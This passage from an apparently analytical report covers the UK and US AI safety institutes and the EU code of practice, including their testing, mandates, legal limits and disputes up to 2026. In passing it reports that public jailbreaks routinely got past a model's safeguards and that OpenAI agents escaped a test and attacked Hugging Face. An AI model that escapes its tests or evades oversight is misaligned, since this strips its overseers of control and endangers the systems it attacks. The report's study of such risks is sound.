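The safety community strongly influenced the research, while civil servants and intelligence officials held much of the management and three of the first seven seats on the advisory board. The taskforce's early staff included people who had worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its first partners included two of those groups and ARC Evals, now called METR. They also included the security firm Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, whose two founders joined the taskforce to develop social evaluations.

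Hogarth's main performance measure was his staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The department had three years of such experience when he arrived. The total had passed 50 by September 2023, reached 150 in November and stood at 168 in January 2024.

Critics of solutionism could cite this measure as a strong example. It leaves out lawyers, economists and anyone who studies how AI affects workplaces, and it would keep rising even if no company ever acted on a test result. But it tracked the shortage that mattered most in 2023, when a department with one specialist had to rely on what companies told it about their models. The measure made less sense once the institute had a team, which by 2026 included more than 100 technical staff.

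The third progress report also announced two departures. Krueger returned to academia and AI safety advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had named as a research director in October 2023, would instead collaborate in other ways, partly so that she could continue other projects. Chowdhury had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team and was the best-known appointee from the research tradition whose members accuse AI safety of solutionism. Her absence narrowed the range of perspectives in the leadership, but Hogarth described the decision as a joint one, and nothing in his account suggests that the institute rejected her views. He also announced that Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts.

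### How the institute tests a model

A test before release has four main steps:

1. The developer gives the institute access to the model. It does this voluntarily, on the basis of the promises made at Bletchley and later agreements.
2. Staff test for dangerous capabilities. On misuse, the institute concentrated at first on chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. It also tests whether a model can deceive people, copy itself or help to build a more powerful model.
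3. Staff attack the safeguards, to see how easily someone could get the model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Some attacks target the whole system, as a criminal would, and others examine one safeguard at a time.
4. The institute gives the results to the developer and to officials. The developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

The second step includes technical work that private testers cannot do. A tester may need secret knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's advice on them is accurate, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave this as a reason for having a public body. The institute has also tested some models jointly with its American counterpart.

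The institute differs most from a regulator at the fourth step. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, each of which gave a company the chance to repair a product. But outsiders can rarely tell what a company did next. The institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (AI Security Institute) that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Those groups are best placed to act on the results, but voters and journalists, who might have put pressure on a company that did nothing, mostly did not see them.

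The institute's founding paper acknowledged that evaluators may underestimate what a model can do, and that there may be fundamental limits to assessing risk through testing. It also acknowledged that governing AI well takes more than risk assessment.

### What the tests have found

In one published evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with those of leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each open model, it worked out how much earlier closed models with similar results had come out. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

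The result matters for any policy that relies on developers' safeguards. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, its developer can block such requests and ban the customer. But within months, someone may be able to download an open model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. The institute can test an open model after release without anyone's permission, but by then nobody can recall the copies.

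The broadest account of the AI Security Institute's work is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The report's central finding was that models were improving extremely fast.

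Newer figures suggest that the pace has increased. In November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the institute had found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, which nearly triples it in a year. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, enough to multiply the length more than fivefold in a year, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

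Open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten, but they may be about as far behind in ability as they were in 2025. Each gap is roughly one doubling, since doublings took eight months at the earlier pace and now take less time. This is a rough calculation because the two studies may not have used the same tasks.

The institute has published doubts about technical safeguards as well as about models. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on filtering dangerous material out of the training data for protein models, a kind of AI that biologists use. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it. A second study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection. Publishing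 such results suggests that the researchers' aim is not only to promote technical fixes.

The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many governments wanted to learn from the work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and its successor, Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

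### Software, grants and alignment research

The AI Security Institute is best known for testing, but it also funds and publishes work that others can use. It has £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers, and more than £15 million for grants. Its own research includes alignment, control (how to oversee a system that may be misaligned), and how society could become more resilient to widespread AI.

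The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. Testers can use it to give different models the same tasks and record the results in a standard format. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They suggest it could become the standard for the testing industry.

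Sharing its testing software, Inspect, gives the institute some influence that it does not have by law. If auditors in Illinois and regulators elsewhere came to expect results in Inspect's format, British officials would have helped decide what counts as evidence. But they would influence only how people test, and others would still decide how much risk to accept.

### Irving's reasons for leaving industry

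Geoffrey Irving's account is useful in assessing the charge of solutionism because his career looks like an example of it. He is best known for "debate", a proposed method of aligning systems more capable than people, and he had led safety teams at two of the largest AI companies before taking a government job in April 2024. He later explained the choice by arguing that coordination is "important and under-resourced".

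In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that every existing safety method still has to pass important conceptual or practical milestones before anyone can rely on it, and that progress has been slow for years. He expects that researchers could find good solutions with enough time, but companies may not give them that time because market pressure constantly favours speed, even where most staff and managers mean well. He argues that governments can help companies and countries coordinate on safer choices, but only if the risks are publicly known. Few senior technical researchers worked close to policy, so he thought he could do more good there than in a company's safety team.

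Irving had a personal reason too. Safety research inside an AI company also speeds up AI development. He thought the benefits often outweighed this, but he was uneasy with that argument.

Irving's argument partly answers the critics. He rejects the view that technology alone will solve the problem, which is how Andrus and colleagues defined the solutionism trap. He argues that researchers cannot finish the technical work unless institutions first slow the race. But the goal is still a technical solution, and the institution's purpose is to give researchers time to reach it. He says little about who should decide whether to build such systems at all, the question that Selbst and colleagues thought people in the trap never ask.

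Irving's main project, on safety cases, shows the same mixture. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. His team worked out what such arguments might look like for models ranging from those too weak to do severe harm to those that might resist control. The content is technical, but the format makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe. Safety cases would have the most force if an official could reject bad ones, but the institute has no power to do so.

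The founding paper described the mission differently, as building the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand AI's risks and govern it. The critics Lazar and Nelson had used the same word that year in calling for a sociotechnical approach. The paper's examples included platforms for the public to give input on training and risk assessment, methods for finding bias in training data, and a process for people to report harm from AI products. It also discussed a possible panel of experts from many disciplines and regions.

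Irving and the founding paper both argue that governments need technical knowledge to govern. Irving worries about companies and countries that cannot stop racing one another, while the founding paper also raises concerns about people whom AI might treat unfairly and who had no say in its design. The institute kept much more of Irving's concern than of the concern about unfair treatment and exclusion. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute listed both Irving and Gal as former staff.

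### A change of name and of scope

Peter Kyle, the Labour government's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

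Kyle also said that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, but the founding paper named societal impacts as one of four early priorities for evaluation. It listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy under that heading. Bias may never have taken up much of the staff's time, but it was officially part of their job in 2023, and Kyle later removed it.

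The change supports the complaint that the institute had a narrow idea of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who count work on bias as AI safety, would have reason to object. Someone wrongly refused a job by a biased system is harmed, and a body that studies only security will not look for that harm. Kyle (2025) replied to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was already dealing with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds "socio-technical solutions", and through its work on AI assurance. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if the other programmes have comparable resources, but a funding competition cannot replace a team with early access to the models.

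The institute still studies some of AI's effects on society, including how it could influence people's opinions and reduce their autonomy, and *Science* published its large experiments on persuasion. It also kept the safety community's main concern. In both documents, Kyle cited Bengio's report to warn that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The safety community's concerns survived the change because ministers could describe them as matters of security, which was harder to do with fairness.

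A minister chose the new name, so it is not good evidence of what the researchers wanted. Governments were competing for AI investment that year, and Kyle introduced his statement with a plan to attract it. Ethics critics were also not the only people who had pressed for a change of direction. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee had complained in 2024 that the government's approach focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. The 2025 change met its request on security but largely ignored societal risks.

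### No power to demand a model or stop one

The institute can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. It cannot order a company to hand over documents, delay a release or fix a fault. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that some developers had not given the institute the access they had promised at Bletchley.

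The problem became much more serious in September 2026. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the reason given: "Because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

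The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged position for granted. Anthropic has many links to the safety community, and Amodei had attended the meeting where the institute began, but these ties did not prevent the interruption or give British officials any right to the model.

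A law requiring access would have only partly helped. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company would then need a strong reason to refuse. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its own. Voluntary access may also lead companies to show researchers more, because the researchers cannot fine them. Pilots similarly report mistakes more freely to bodies that do not punish them.

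The institute's dependence on companies could also compromise its independence. If it embarrasses a developer, it may lose access to that developer's next model. It has also recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding as a result. Public money pays its staff, its appointees fall under the civil service's conflict-of-interest rules, and its warnings about the speed of progress have not been convenient for the industry. But as long as most results remain private, outsiders have to take its independence partly on trust.

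Some MPs have found the institute hard to reach. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which members would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The dispute is minor, but the institute has no founding statute setting out what it owes Parliament, so MPs have to rely on ministers and on requests like this one.

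The successor committee's report on 18 November went much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's expertise but pointed out that Britain had no law on frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including these:

- There is no legal right of access to models and no independent check on companies' safety claims.
- Companies do not have to report incidents.
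- No official has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
- Liability and the protection of whistleblowers are inadequate.
- Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. The committee wanted the government to decide this and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

Britain can examine AI models better than almost any other government, but it does not impose legal duties on developers as California does. California's emergency office cannot examine a model, but the state's law would keep more of its value than the British institute would if evaluations turned out to be unreliable.

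The institute would still be of some use to ministers after a test had failed. They could draw on advice from people like Jade Leung, and on the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause a major incident. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security. She had earlier advised Keir Starmer when he was prime minister. She told The Star that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with institutions such as governments.

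Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could gain influence without becoming a regulator by helping to set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them, giving public bodies a list of approved testers. This would change the institute's authority, moving it from examining models towards deciding who is competent to examine them. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

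### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government began drafting a bill. According to media reports summarised in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers. These changes would have dealt with much of the criticism about the institute's powers and independence. By late 2026 Parliament had passed no such law.

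Ministers defended the delay by arguing that the law should govern uses of AI rather than models. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build evidence. According to Westminster Brief, a minister gave a similar answer in May when an MP suggested that voluntary commitments were insufficient, and pointed to new powers over chatbots. The argument has the same weakness as Newsom's objection to SB 1047, and it also does not cover models that escape during a test, before anyone has put them to use.

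Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for the manifesto promise has grown stronger since 2024, when it rested on what AI might one day do. By 2026, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major incident.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has moved some way towards legislation but has not accepted the strongest proposal, a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support the ban, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

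In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out a narrower route through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Ministers would consider how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect essential services from AI that evades human oversight. A duty to report near misses could cover events like the Hugging Face attack, which California officials judged to be outside SB 53. Narayan, now the AI minister, also told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control, but he had no power to make them comply.

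The institute's November letter had a visible effect. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without people, and that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. Burnham also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under it, developers would report incidents quickly and have independent experts check how they manage risks.

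The UK's cyber security bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the government's description. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the company that built the agent might not. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and has offered them the institute's help with evaluations. He has also given the institute the task of publishing proposed international standards for the G20 to discuss, which is closer to rule-making than anything in its founding paper.

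## The US AI Safety Institute: staffing, voluntary agreements and a change of mandate

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and write guidelines for developers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took "safety" out of its mission, though its staff kept testing models for many of the same dangers. Like the British institute, it has never had legal power over AI companies. In June 2026 a different part of the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

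### An office without a statute

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department a list of tasks on AI, and the department set up the institute to help carry them out. No act of Congress defined the institute's powers. It was part of NIST, which calls its mission "nonregulatory" and works closely with industry, and was therefore better suited to testing than to enforcement.

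The institute also had little money. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced in March 2024 that NIST would get up to $10 million to establish the institute, VentureBeat reported. Britain had started its taskforce with £100 million.

As SB 1047's backers had feared, Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute stayed open, but it now depended on the goodwill of an administration that had campaigned against the policy behind it.

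### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, as the institute's head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern", and advise on reducing the risks.

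VentureBeat had reported some weeks earlier that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", and VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST. Ars Technica later looked for public statements from staff who were thinking of leaving and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so some staff may have resigned quietly.

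Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano. Biden's order had directed NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, he said, and Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that. But Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. NIST was used to well-grounded measurement, and a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was new to it.

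The scientists at NIST worried that the safety community would bring speculation into a measurement laboratory. This is a better objection than the one about Christiano's beliefs, and his qualifications don't answer it. It is also nearly the opposite of the complaint from critics of solutionism, who say the safety community reduces political questions to measurement.

The rest of the leadership was less technical than Christiano. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had a doctorate in social anthropology. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was to ensure the institute heard from civil society. Mark Latonero, who ran international work, had been a consultant to the UN's human rights office. Of the seven leaders the department named, only Christiano had well-known ties to the AI safety community. Their backgrounds suggested that the institute could also address questions that critics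 accuse that community of ignoring.

### Who pays for AI expertise in Washington

Suspicion of Christiano was part of a larger argument about funders' influence on AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, has supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon places people who understand emerging technology as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics argue that an office with no AI specialist can get one cheaply this way, but may also adopt the funder's priorities and rank catastrophic risks above bias or effects on jobs.

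In December 2023, before the institute had done much work, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to complain about research grants it was planning in connection with the institute. According to VentureBeat, they criticised a lack of transparency and the failure to announce a competition. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to effective altruism. This complaint is stronger than the general one about fellows, because a public body ought to advertise its grants whoever is likely to win them.

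Defenders of fellowships usually reply that the host office interviews the fellows, supervises them and makes the decisions. Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress for decades, and few people call that capture. Fellowships do give a funder's preferred experts access, but showing undue influence requires identifying a decision that officials would not otherwise have made. Kaushik's defence of Christiano suggests this would be difficult, since the tasks in question came from the president's order. A critic could answer that the people who draft such orders also take advice.

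The spending, like the community's lobbying for laws, is evidence against the charge of solutionism. But an office that gets most of its AI advice from people chosen for technical knowledge may more readily see the need for a test than for, say, a change in labour law.

### What the companies agreed to in 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, the same month California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a way for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would study how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

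Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding. NIST would not publish them, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore could not learn how long testers would have with a model, or what a company had promised to do if testers found something alarming. OpenAI signed its non-binding agreement while opposing SB 1047, which would have let a court penalise the company.

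### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The American and British institutes published their first joint test of a new model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October. The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards.

For the hacking and programming tasks, testers used the model as an agent. They gave it a goal and some software tools, and it generated a command. A program ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer and returned the output to the model, which then generated the next command. This continued until the agent succeeded or ran out of steps. Testers first tried practice tasks and fixed any faults in their set-up, because a badly built test can make a model look weaker than it is.

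NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compared the results with those of an older Claude model and two models from OpenAI.

| Tester and task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% solved | 29% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that people achieved | 57% | 48% |
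| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Small gaps in these figures mean little. The difference between 32.5 and 35 per cent of 40 challenges is one challenge, and the two institutes disagreed about whether Claude was the best of the group at hacking.

The biology results depended heavily on the design of the test. The American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and the model did much worse than human experts on most kinds of question. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, an ability that a test without the software would have missed. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

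The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British testers used both public jailbreaks and their own, and could routinely get past the model's safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against using the results to judge whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a pre-release version for a limited period and expected users to discover techniques that they had missed. Their tests had also cost far less than paying people to do the same tasks, so a determined attacker with more money might get better results from the model.

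These cautions are scientifically sound, but they left the decision about release to Anthropic, which received the initial findings beforehand and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, since an attacker gains little by breaking the safeguards of a model with modest skills. But no public official was responsible for deciding, and the results became public four weeks after the release. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, again with limited access, and published results for three areas, which did not include safeguards.

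### From safety to standards

In February 2025 the institute seemed likely to close. Vice President JD Vance had spoken of moving away from AI safety, and Axios (2025) reported that observers expected the institute's focus to change even if it kept its staff. The administration also reportedly planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees at NIST. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the cuts might end the institute. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month and later joined Anthropic.

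On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would continue as CAISI, and complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) nevertheless gave the centre a mission largely about national security. The centre would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, write security guidelines, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

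CAISI's new tasks included comparing American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and looking for hidden backdoors in the foreign systems. Raimondo's institute had aimed for globally aligned guidance on AI, whereas Lutnick told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The new mandate made CAISI the industry's main point of contact with the government, but did not include Reich's task of bringing in civil society.

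Lutnick also told evaluators to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Someone could cite that phrase to keep the centre from working on the safety community's main fear, loss of control over advanced AI, because that risk is hard to demonstrate before something goes wrong. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That was true of the testing work, as CAISI and the British institute continued to examine Anthropic's safeguards before releases in 2025. Anthropic said their findings helped it strengthen those safeguards. The institute had also set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with members from the Defense and Energy departments and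 the National Security Agency. The taskforce kept growing, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

CAISI therefore kept most of the technical work and lost much of the rest, as happened in Britain when ministers moved work on bias elsewhere. Lutnick, who made the choice, was unsympathetic to the safety community, so his decision is better evidence of which parts of the community's programme other people find useful than of whether the critics were right. The government disliked the word "safety" but still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It had much less use for an office that would bring outside groups' criticism to officials.

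### New agreements and three directors in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release, and said it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit its new mandate, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Musk's AI businesses had stayed out of the institute's work on guidelines under Biden, so the renamed centre covered more of the industry than the original.

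The centre's leadership was less stable. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out Collin Burns, an AI researcher, after four days as director because of his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over in April and left after three months. CyberScoop reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily.

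Christiano's critics had objected to ties to a movement and the White House to ties to a company, but both disputes came from a shortage of independent experts. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or for groups close to those companies. If a government rules out people with such ties, it will have trouble filling the job, but ignoring the ties gives people reason to doubt its independence.

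### The June order and the silence of the testers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on access to new models, two months after Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
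2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security pointed out that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create such a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the voluntary version could fail if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

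The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the centre's experts for winning the trust of leading AI companies and for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

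There is a case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a computer could help other people do it. But officials could have kept publishing reports like the 2024 one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave scores, methods and limitations but withheld sensitive biology results. Without published results, voters and companies' customers have no government findings to compare with what a developer says about its own model.

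### A model withdrawn by letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The company removed both models from public use until 1 July.

Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Export controls normally apply to goods or technology that leave the country. The weights of a model like Fable stay on American servers, and Tech Policy Press noted that only access to its abilities crosses the border, so the law is unsettled. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was a jailbreak found by Amazon, and objected that the decision was made without a formal testing process or agreed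 threshold.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who called the approval system opaque and "almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for failing to hire experts. The criticism about hiring is only partly fair, because CAISI had experts and had spent two years building working relationships with both companies. But nothing in the order or in export law required officials to act on CAISI's findings.

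The June decision is a difficult case for the view that institutional measures cure solutionism. It was almost purely institutional, since it took a release decision away from a company and would have worked equally well if every capability evaluation were worthless. Under SB 1047, California would have had to persuade a court before keeping a model off the market, whereas Anthropic received a letter and had no public standard to meet. The safety community had argued for years that companies should not have the last word on releases, but giving that power to officials who need not explain their decisions leaves the public with little more say than before.

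The framework that might have set such a standard remained secret. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of its hacking tests, according to an official who did not describe the measures or say how the government would report the results. De Mooy (2026) noted that the NSA-led group did not have to disclose how it assessed models. The White House still had not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

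### Licensing in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though he accepts that no single one creates a licence. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so a request from the same government was hard to regard as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

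The description fits how companies now have to behave, though a licensing system usually has an application, a standard and a way to appeal. Companies facing this one can't tell in advance what will satisfy the government. Conner worries most about favouritism, because a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon dispute. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

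Such a law would also give CAISI's work a definite use, because officials would need evidence that could hold up in court. CAISI's testers can already produce that evidence, but the administration now decides whether to ask for it, act on it or publish it.

The secrecy affects other governments too. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown about the framework, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute had already lost its access for a time, and the framework, which might have explained why, was still unpublished.

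## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: technical detail under a binding law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that companies can adopt to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Independent experts, several of them from the AI safety community, wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter describes tests and safeguards in far more detail than any of the American state laws do. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the Act or have its model withdrawn from the European market.

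### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, called providers, and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The second group must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, though the Act does not specify which tests are good enough.

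European standards bodies would normally supply that detail, but they often take three years or longer. Farrell and Emborg (2025), who work for the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, explain that the code provides it until standards exist. A company that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the code. The Commission then focuses on whether the company keeps its commitments, and may count them in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must obey the same law but demonstrate compliance some other way, and it can expect more requests for information.

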